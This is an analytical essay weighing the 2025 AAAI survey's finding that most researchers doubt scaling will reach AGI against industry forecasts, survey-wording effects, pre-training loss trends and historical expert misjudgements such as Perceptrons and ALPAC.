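# How much weight AI safety planning should give to expert consensus that current methods will stall

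## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Most of the researchers who answered a 2025 survey doubted that current methods of improving AI would lead to AGI, while many people at the companies that build the most capable models expect it within a few years. Safety planners have to act before it is clear who is right, so they have to decide how much weight to give the researchers' doubt.

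The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scientific society, ran the survey and collected answers from 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025) gives that figure alongside statements from two company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI had just written that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that it "could come as early as 2026".

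This looks like a flat contradiction. Whether it is one depends on what each side means by scaling and by AGI.

### Scaling and current methods

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. Developers train a network rather than writing rules for it. They feed it examples, measure its error, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the error shrinks. This method is called deep learning. Scaling means doing it with more computing power ("compute"), data and parameters, but broadly the same methods. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a research group that measures what AI models can do, uses "scaling" in the same way.

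Scaling became a strategy because its returns are so regular. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern as a power law in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. In its simplest form, a model's error L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small positive number. Doubling C multiplies the error by 2^(−α), whatever the model's size. But L is error at the training task, which for a language model is mostly predicting the next piece of text. Nobody has a law that converts L into the ability to run a laboratory, and Sarma and colleagues call the link between such measures and general intelligence unclear. Error could keep falling exactly as the power law predicts without the models ever reaching AGI.

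Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If that rate continued to 2030, compute would grow roughly 3,000-fold.

By early 2025, "current methods" included much more than bigger networks. The expensive first stage was pre-training, in which a model processes huge amounts of text, images and code for weeks or months and gains broad general knowledge. Next came fine-tuning, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. The reward can be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct.

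Two further methods were newer. The first was to let a trained model use more compute on each problem by writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before it answers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the same review, reports that OpenAI's o1, an early model that worked this way, scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for the company's GPT-4o. The second was to build agents by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser and to software that lets it plan, remember and act over many steps.

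It matters a lot whether these newer methods count as scaling. In January 2025, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues still described extra compute at the time of use as a new type of scaling. A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that improvements were coming increasingly from fine-tuning and compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. A researcher who answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey while thinking only of bigger pre-training runs might have been right about those runs but wrong about where the field was heading. It makes sense to count everything in the last two paragraphs as current methods, since all of it existed when the respondents answered. That makes the sceptics' claim bolder, because more methods have to fail for it to be true.

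### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and placed that year's chatbots at the lowest. METR's definition requires a system that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. Others use a financial threshold, such as $100 billion in profits.

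The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same and the forecasts came from the same population of researchers.

Some disagreement between disciplines has a similar source. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, while economists usually forecast when it will change wages or output. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct.

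The earlier date usually matters more for safety. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no one sells access to it, and it need not meet any definition of AGI. So a plan that relaxes precautions because of a sceptic's forecast about AGI can turn out badly even if the forecast is right.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who cite the 76% often conflate different claims. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* went directly from the survey result to the separate claim that returns on the investment are diminishing. People make at least three different claims, which require different plans.

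"Stall" can mean that progress halts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues include such a scenario, developed with the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. In it, AI in 2030 is about as able as it was in 2025, quick at tasks that take people hours but unreliable and in need of checking. They compare this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. A collapse in investment or a shortage of chips would also halt progress, even if the methods themselves had not reached a limit. Progress in the first year counted against this scenario. The 2026 edition of the review reported that the best agents could finish software tasks just over two hours long half the time. METR's estimate for a model released in late November 2025, which Sarma and colleagues cite, was nearly five hours.

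The second claim is that progress will continue but stop short of AGI, which still allows for very capable machines. In the OECD's scenario of slower progress, AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that still cannot robustly learn new skills. In its scenario of continued progress, they complete professional digital work that would take a person a month, though people typically still set the direction. Even these systems could be called "short of AGI", and they would need a serious safety plan.

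The third claim is that AGI needs new ideas. Taken alone it carries no date. The ideas might come next year or in 2070.

The stall claim, as the term is used from here on, is the claim that current methods will stop short of a stated goal, whatever new methods may later achieve. It is a sufficiency judgement, a verdict on whether a method will be enough. The 76% concerns exactly this, and it is therefore weaker evidence about dates than it looks. Let s be the probability that the stall claim is true for AGI, n the probability of AGI by some date if it is true, and c the probability of AGI by that date if it is false. Then

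P(AGI by the date) = s·n + (1 − s)·c.

With the made-up values s = 0.8, n = 0.25 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Two-thirds of that comes from cases where the sceptics are right about current methods. A planner who hears "scaling will not get there" and concludes "not soon" is assuming that n is close to zero, which the survey respondents never said.

### How the dispute over scaling divides forecasters

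Sarma and colleagues treat this as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Their review synthesizes other people's forecasts, so it is useful mainly for how it sorts the positions. Language models drafted most of the text, and the four researchers directed, checked and revised it.

"Scaling maximalists" expect current architectures, more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is a sound foundation but will not be enough by itself. Some of them expect a few well-aimed innovations to close the gap in the mid-2030s to 2040s, while others expect a more radical departure, with AGI arriving in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" mostly doubt that the economy will absorb AGI quickly, though they may accept that AGI itself is near.

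Maximalists and the paradigm-shift camp disagree about whether the scaling laws will continue to hold, and whether the abilities they deliver will add up to general intelligence. Maximalists note that the laws have held across several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. As evidence that scaling can lead to general intelligence, they cite the breadth of what large models can do. Their opponents reply that high-quality human text is finite, and one estimate is that language models will have used up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. They add that fluent text doesn't prove understanding. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and proposed a different architecture that would learn by observation.

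Some evidence in this dispute doesn't help either side much. Researchers had reported that certain abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring the same outputs on a continuous scale, instead of pass or fail, makes many of these jumps vanish. This weakens claims of sudden leaps, but it is also consistent with steady progress from scale.

The stronger form of the sceptical position matters most for planning. It holds that current systems fall short of AGI and could not "invent the architectures that would" reach it, because the missing ideas need conceptual leaps that such systems cannot reliably make. On this view, people will have to supply those ideas.

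If the stall claim is true and this stronger view is false, today's methods fall short of AGI but can automate much of AI research, and the automated researchers find what was missing. AGI could then arrive about as early as the insiders expect. Sarma and colleagues summarise Amodei as describing a similar loop, in which systems good at coding and research produce the next generation of models. An insider who thinks this way could have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still expect AGI in two years.

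The claim that current methods will stall gives planners more time only if new ideas also come slowly, from both machines and people. The stronger view is a claim about what AI systems could do in early 2026, so each new generation of models is a new test of it. OpenAI described one February 2026 model as "instrumental in creating itself". Helping with engineering is far short of inventing an architecture, but it is a step in the direction the stronger view rules out.

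### Who has to plan

AI companies, governments and research funders all make safety plans, but only some of their decisions depend on whether they expect current methods to stall. The leading companies tie many of their safeguards to tests for specific dangerous abilities. These safeguards take effect when a model fails a test, regardless of what anyone believed about AGI. The forecast does affect how early a company must have the safeguards ready and how many of its researchers work on problems that only much more capable systems would pose.

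For governments, strict near-term safety requirements make most sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs if it is far off. The capacity to test models is worth having in either case, as Sarma and colleagues advise. Funders face the question most directly, because a grant for controlling today's kind of model may lose much of its value if a different kind replaces it. All of them face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful but conclusive evidence may come too late to use.

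### Four answers

One answer is to follow the scientific majority, because knowledgeable people with less to gain from the technology mostly expect current methods to stall. O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, object that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, and they urge scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology. Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told Barfield in an interview that the companies "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". But O'Donovan and colleagues give deference only limited support, since they also criticise surveys that treat researchers as having special insight into the future.

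Others would follow company insiders and measured trends. People inside the companies see models before the public does, and the measurable trends have been steep. The length of software task that agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The companies have also backed their view with money. Sarma and colleagues compare more than $300 billion a year of spending on AI infrastructure with the roughly $500 million that the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom cost over a decade. They also warn that this evidence is circular, because the firms that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts.

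A third group would have planners turn the views of both sides into probabilities and combine them, because each side knows something the other does not and has a bias that can at least be described. The difficulty is in choosing the weights. AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, while the reverse is true of professional forecasters, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for ranking either above the other on AGI. They would rather have planners understand the theory of progress behind each forecast than average the dates.

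The last answer is to plan for the dangerous case whatever its exact probability. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, "we'd put some time into planning for it". Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy*, a Harvard policy brief, that companies are openly working towards AGI, that even some of the most sceptical researchers do not rule it out this decade, and that a public that waits may lose its chance to shape the outcome. This approach is attractive because it relies least on forecasts. But it sets no limit on spending, since a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any amount, and a planner with a fixed budget still needs some idea of how likely the dangerous case is.

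## What the surveys of AI researchers asked and what follows from the answers

The best-known result from surveys of AI researchers doesn't give that likelihood. The 76% is the share of respondents who chose a phrase, and they weren't asked for a probability. Other surveys asked for probabilities and dates, and the answers differed by decades when the wording changed.

### The AAAI survey

The survey grew out of a larger study. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write about the state of the field, and they worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Rossi also wanted to hear from the rest of the society, so AAAI surveyed its community on the same topics. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About 20% were students. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in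 Asia and 19% in Europe.

About 90 of the survey's 475 respondents (19 per cent) worked at companies, and these could have been any companies that do AI research. So we can't infer from the survey what the people who train the largest models believe.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, took the questions on reasoning. O'Donovan and colleagues, who quote the 76%, give only the total of 475 respondents, and there appears to be no separate count for the AGI question. If the same share answered that question, the 76% would be about 200 of 260 people, with a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, which hardly matters. Self-selection could matter a lot more, because someone who finds talk of AGI silly might skip the topic or might make a point of answering it.

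The question, as O'Donovan and colleagues quote it, was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. It did not define AGI. It also gave no date, so a respondent who expected scaling to produce AGI in 2090 and one who expected it never to had no way to show that difference in their answers. "Unlikely" could mean 2% to one respondent and 35% to another.

That last gap makes it hard to turn the result into a probability, because the published figure fits quite different averages. If the 76% meant a 0.1 chance that scaling suffices and everyone else meant 0.5, the average is 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.5, or about 0.2. If the 76% meant 0.3 and everyone else meant 0.7, the average is about 0.4.

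The answers on reasoning suggest why some respondents doubted current methods. AAAI asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would need. (Symbolic AI works with explicit facts and rules of logic, while deep learning adjusts numbers.) Of those who took this topic, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three-quarters or more. Leading language models are far less than half symbolic. If the people who answered the AGI question thought likewise, many of them were expressing a view about which kind of method works, more than about the amount of computing power. The answers also suggest that the society's members lean towards a tradition that rivals deep learning, though we can't tell from the survey whether this reflects expertise or loyalty.

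Another answer from the same survey weighs against treating the 76% who doubted scaling as a reason to relax. Given the choice, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% (76 + 77 − 100) doubted scaling and still preferred the cautious aim, so they did not treat their doubt as a reason against caution.

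### Surveys that asked for dates

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk, asked AI researchers to predict dates for advances in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the latest round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Most of the groups compared in the paper had responded at similar rates. The median dates of 2047 and 2116 come from this round.

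The survey described full automation in two ways. In one, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, machines could do this for every occupation. The researchers also varied what respondents had to supply. Half of them named the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, whose medians are these:

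| What respondents had to supply | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In the column for tasks, respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 20 years away, around 2043. Those asked for the chance after a set number of years gave only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40, around 2063. The form of the question alone moved the 50% date by two decades.

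Respondents expected machines to be able to take over every occupation 50 years later than they expected machines to beat people at every task. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation" and something on a screen when they read "task". Whatever the reason, the two dates can't both be treated as forecasts of the same event.

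The forecast also depends on how the answers are summarized. Adamczewski combined the answers to both descriptions and took the median respondent, where earlier analysts had averaged probabilities. This gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The much-quoted date of 2047 comes from the same survey. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method, but is very sure that analysts should show how far respondents disagree. It's odd to speak of a consensus when they disagree this much. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. For the end of the century, the answers about occupations cluster near zero and near certainty.

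Researchers' forecasts also change quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and over that period the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that forecasts of this kind also hide how unsure and varied researchers are. Their own survey, from University College London, asked mostly about attitudes. They wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The only statement about AGI was that it "is inevitable", and the researchers deliberately left the term undefined. 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed.

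That result need not contradict the AAAI one, because a researcher can believe both that AGI is bound to come and that scaling won't bring it. If the two surveys had reached the same people, at least 27% (76 + 51 − 100) would have held both beliefs. They sampled different people, so the figure is only an illustration, but a large group of researchers with both beliefs would explain the two results. Someone in that group would advise a safety planner very differently from someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy.

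Ten per cent of respondents who rejected the claim that AGI is inevitable named hype as their chief worry about AI, against 2% of those who accepted it. People working in firms named hype more often than people in universities did, 7% against 4%, so concern about hype isn't confined to academics.

O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and AAAI published its results in March 2025, so both surveys are old by the standards of this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events of all kinds.

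In April and May 2026 the institute gave the panel a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with 2047 as their median year.

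Newspapers tend to quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional forecast of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 by 2039 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 by 2050. (The product of two medians isn't exactly the median of the products, but it's close enough here.) So the panel gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within 13 years. The definition used makes the forecast date later, because it excludes any system that a company keeps to itself, that is too expensive, or that half the panel refuses to call AGI. A dangerous system could therefore arrive years before the date the panel is forecasting.

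### The Stanford panel on data and compute

The most recent expert judgement is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. AI100, based at Stanford, asks a panel to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a panel of 12 led by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks the approach is running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects future gains to depend on better algorithms, more compact models and letting models reason for longer.

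The panel forecast a change in direction, although the headline over Constantin's article, in which scaling is "running out of road", could easily be read as a claim that current methods will stall. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's complete takeaway, that data and compute constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute", meaning extra computing when the model is used. The panel also said that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should surprise us just as much if the pace holds. It warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

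AI100 should add less to the AAAI result than a second survey would, because some of the same people worked on both. Wooldridge was one of the 24 researchers behind the AAAI study, and Peter Norvig, another member of the Stanford panel, contributed to that study's chapter on AGI. But twelve people who agree on a text can also explain their reasons, which a questionnaire doesn't provide. Those reasons are useful because claims about data and compute constraints can be checked.

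### How a sceptical majority fits with a large near-term chance

The formula from the previous section needs s, the probability that current methods fall short, and the chances of AGI by some date if they do (n) and if they don't (c). Take s = 0.8, so that scaling suffices with probability 0.2, which is one of the readings of the AAAI survey worked out above. Let the date be 2035, with c = 0.8 and n = 0.25. Then

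P(AGI by 2035) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36.

Someone with these beliefs would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI, but should still plan for a more than one-in-three chance of AGI within nine years.

The inputs are made up, so what matters is how the result responds to them. With c held at 0.8:

| | n = 0.05 | n = 0.25 | n = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
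| s = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Moving down the middle column, from mild to strong doubt about scaling, lowers the total from 0.42 to 0.31. Moving along the middle row, which varies the speed at which someone finds the missing ideas (n), raises it from 0.20 to 0.56. The AAAI survey, the source of the most famous number in this debate, is evidence about s but not n, so it informs the input that affects the total less, at least over these ranges.

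The 0.36 figure is not the experts' own forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives only about 0.20 by 2039, four years after the 2035 date used for 0.36. A panellist who accepts s = 0.8 can reach 0.20 by choosing lower values for the other inputs, such as c = 0.5 and n = 0.125. The AI Impacts survey is harder to compare with 0.36 because its averaged answers differ for tasks and occupations. For tasks, they reach 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so the probability for 2035 is between the two, roughly near 0.36. For occupations, they don't reach 20% until 2051. Planners who want to use researchers' opinions as evidence about dates should use the surveys that asked about dates, and should allow for the disagreement between them.

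The Stanford panel's worries about data and money affect c, because current methods could be enough in principle and still fail to get there by 2035 if nobody can afford the training runs. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for that reason, the total falls from 0.36 to 0.28.

### Compute, algorithms and the literal claim

The analysis so far assumes the respondents are right that scaling won't be enough. Progress since they answered partly tests that assumption, and some of the most useful data comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. On 4 December, he published the pre-training loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pre-training loss is the L in the power law, measured before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on development,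 and Kaplan replied with reasons why the measure isn't enough.

*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026), drawing on the article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a fuller account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it accounts for most of the growth in what models can do, and that the total compute of a training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Kaplan even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

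Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, had practically the same pre-training loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, an index that Anthropic builds from many different tests. The gap was wider between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, which had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text than o3, a later reasoning model, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for these differences in scores. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different data and that Anthropic ran the tests under differing conditions, so comparisons between companies are loose, but the pattern also appears within each company.

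This is fairly good evidence for one version of what the AAAI respondents believed, which is that larger pre-training runs wouldn't be enough on their own. Anyone who thought so in early 2025 can cite GPT-4.5 as support. By Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's pre-training loss had also stopped falling when the respondents answered.

The same evidence counts against the claim that AI will stall, because gains came from sources other than scaling. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. Both analyses link the change to reasoning models. Progress therefore sped up during the period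 in which most surveyed researchers expected scaling to fall short.

Pre-training has since recovered too. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 in its best released model, according to 机器之心, and an internal model of November 2026 had reached 0.225. METR estimates, according to Radar Digital, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in abilities did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree on why. The Stanford panel warns that good training data is running out, but pre-training loss, which a shortage ought to affect first, has not yet stopped falling.

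Most of this "algorithmic progress" consists of reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and better training recipes, all of which existed in some form when the AAAI respondents answered. On the broad meaning of "current methods" used here, that progress counts in favour of current methods. Sceptics could object that algorithmic progress means new methods and so supports their view, and they would be right about some of it.

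Algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all use it. And many improvements help much only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Someone tallying the causes of progress would credit the fourfold gain to the algorithm, but a company with little compute would never have seen it. If the Stanford panel is right that compute is becoming unaffordable, some algorithmic progress would slow along with scaling.

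### The abilities that sceptics say are missing

Sceptics can accept all of this and still reply that test scores are rising while the abilities that separate these systems from general intelligence are as absent as ever. The abilities they list usually include continual learning, memory and causal reasoning. The published survey results don't show how many of the 76% had these in mind, but the reply deserves an answer on each.

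Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier knowledge, as a new employee does over the first year. Commercial AI products still lack this ability. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, and the developer adds skills by training another model. But developers now do that very quickly. Anthropic's loss curve includes five models that it released in 2026 alone. Replacing a model every couple of months is a clumsy substitute for learning on the job, and it doesn't teach the model the habits of a particular office, but it means a gap in a model's abilities may not last long.

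AI systems do better on memory, thanks to engineering around the network. Agents keep notes and files to consult later, and the length of task they can complete is a crude sign of how well this works. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could do software tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, by METR's measure. Before the survey closed, METR had measured another model at just over three hours. Three hours of programming requires keeping track of what one has tried, but completing such a task is weak evidence of the sort of memory that lets a colleague recall months later why the team dropped an idea.

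Causal reasoning is the hardest to judge. It means working out what would happen if something changed, rather than knowing which things usually occur together. An agent that finds a bug by altering one line and rerunning the program is doing something very like it, though a sceptic will say that the agent has seen many similar bugs. The Stanford panel's view that AI is shortening research timescales in science is some evidence against the sceptic, because much of scientific work is finding causes, but people still choose most of the questions. No existing test would settle the matter for both sides, so sceptics could keep claiming that current methods can't reason causally after almost any amount of progress. Planners should therefore be wary of giving that claim much weight.

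Whether a missing ability matters also depends on the goal. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by the tasks a system can do, so a system that its maker retrains every two months might qualify without learning anything on the job. A system may need none of the three abilities to help someone build a weapon.

If one of them does need a new idea, the sceptic still has to say how long the idea will take, which is n again. METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, recently found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). If AI systems doing research are the cause, missing ideas may come sooner than the sceptics' experience of the field would suggest. But the evidence is thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most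 informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative reading in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared and coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Progress at each company was roughly steady before and after its one doubling. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. In that case, Anthropic's doubling was a single step that came from a known method, and planners can infer little from it about how fast anyone will find an unknown one.

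## Past expert judgements about AI methods

AI researchers have been judging which methods will work since the 1950s, and many of their judgements are now old enough to check. Their record offers some guide to how far planners should trust the 76% who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey. The relevance of each past judgement depends on exactly what the experts were judging, who they were, whether most of their field agreed, what happened afterwards, and which parts proved right.

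An expert can test a method with the training procedures, data and computers available at the time. But to rule out everything that later researchers might build on the same basic idea, the expert has to foresee what other people will invent.

### Single-layer neural networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It had a layer of fixed detectors, each responding to part of an image, and a final unit that weighted their outputs, added them up and returned "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Training changed only the weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can compute.

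The usual illustration is the exclusive-or function, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and θ its threshold. To compute exclusive-or, it has to satisfy four conditions:

- 0 ≤ θ (both inputs are 0, so the output must be 0)
- w₁ > θ (only x₁ is 1)
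- w₂ > θ (only x₂ is 1)
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ (both inputs are 1, so the output must be 0)

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every input. Adding thousands more detectors that each cover only some of the inputs doesn't help. This may be the closest anyone in AI has come to proving that a method will stall, since it shows that making a machine bigger without changing its structure will never reach a stated goal.

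Adding a second layer lets a perceptron compute exclusive-or, which a single layer cannot do. One hidden unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 when both are, and the final unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. People knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the hidden units. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending perceptrons to more layers would prove "sterile". They presented this as intuition and invited other researchers to confirm or reject it.

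The proof still holds, but the guess failed in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train hidden layers. The procedure works backwards from the output, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusting it to reduce that error. Developers train today's language models with back-propagation too.

It's harder to tell whether most researchers shared the guess, because nobody polled them. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes a standard textbook as saying that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" afterwards, but funding can disappear for many reasons. The sociologist Olazaran studied the controversy and argues that the official account, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, emerged as supporters of symbolic AI gained control of money and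 authority. At the time, researchers interpreted the mathematics in various ways. The official history changed again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. So the popular story that the field wrongly gave up after one book partly reflects which approach was winning.

### Machine translation and speech recognition

Machine translation is better documented. By 1964, US government agencies had funded research on it for about a decade and wanted independent advice. The National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, with members from linguistics, psychology and computing. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation strictly, as turning source text into useful text in another language with no human translator or editor. The committee found that nobody had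 translated general scientific text by machine in that sense, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" that anyone would.

The committee's evidence was good. One group at Georgetown University had worked for eight years and still needed human editors, which made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In a reading test on Russian physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation and scored 29% lower on comprehension. The programs mostly substituted words by dictionary and rearranged them by rule, so they handled ambiguity badly. Of the four programs whose output the committee printed, two gave "onion/bow" for a Russian word that can mean either, and another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The committee also noticed that the output of a famous 1954 demonstration, which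 used simple or selected sentences ("They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine"), was easier to read than anything from 1964.

ALPAC was more careful about the future than its reputation suggests. Its members wrote that they thought machine translation was very unlikely to come quickly, but that they could not guarantee it wouldn't. They also printed a letter from Victor Yngve, a leading researcher in the field at MIT. Yngve agreed that the existing systems served no useful purpose without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, and thought it "anybody's guess" when. He judged the existing method separately from what might follow it, and was right about both.

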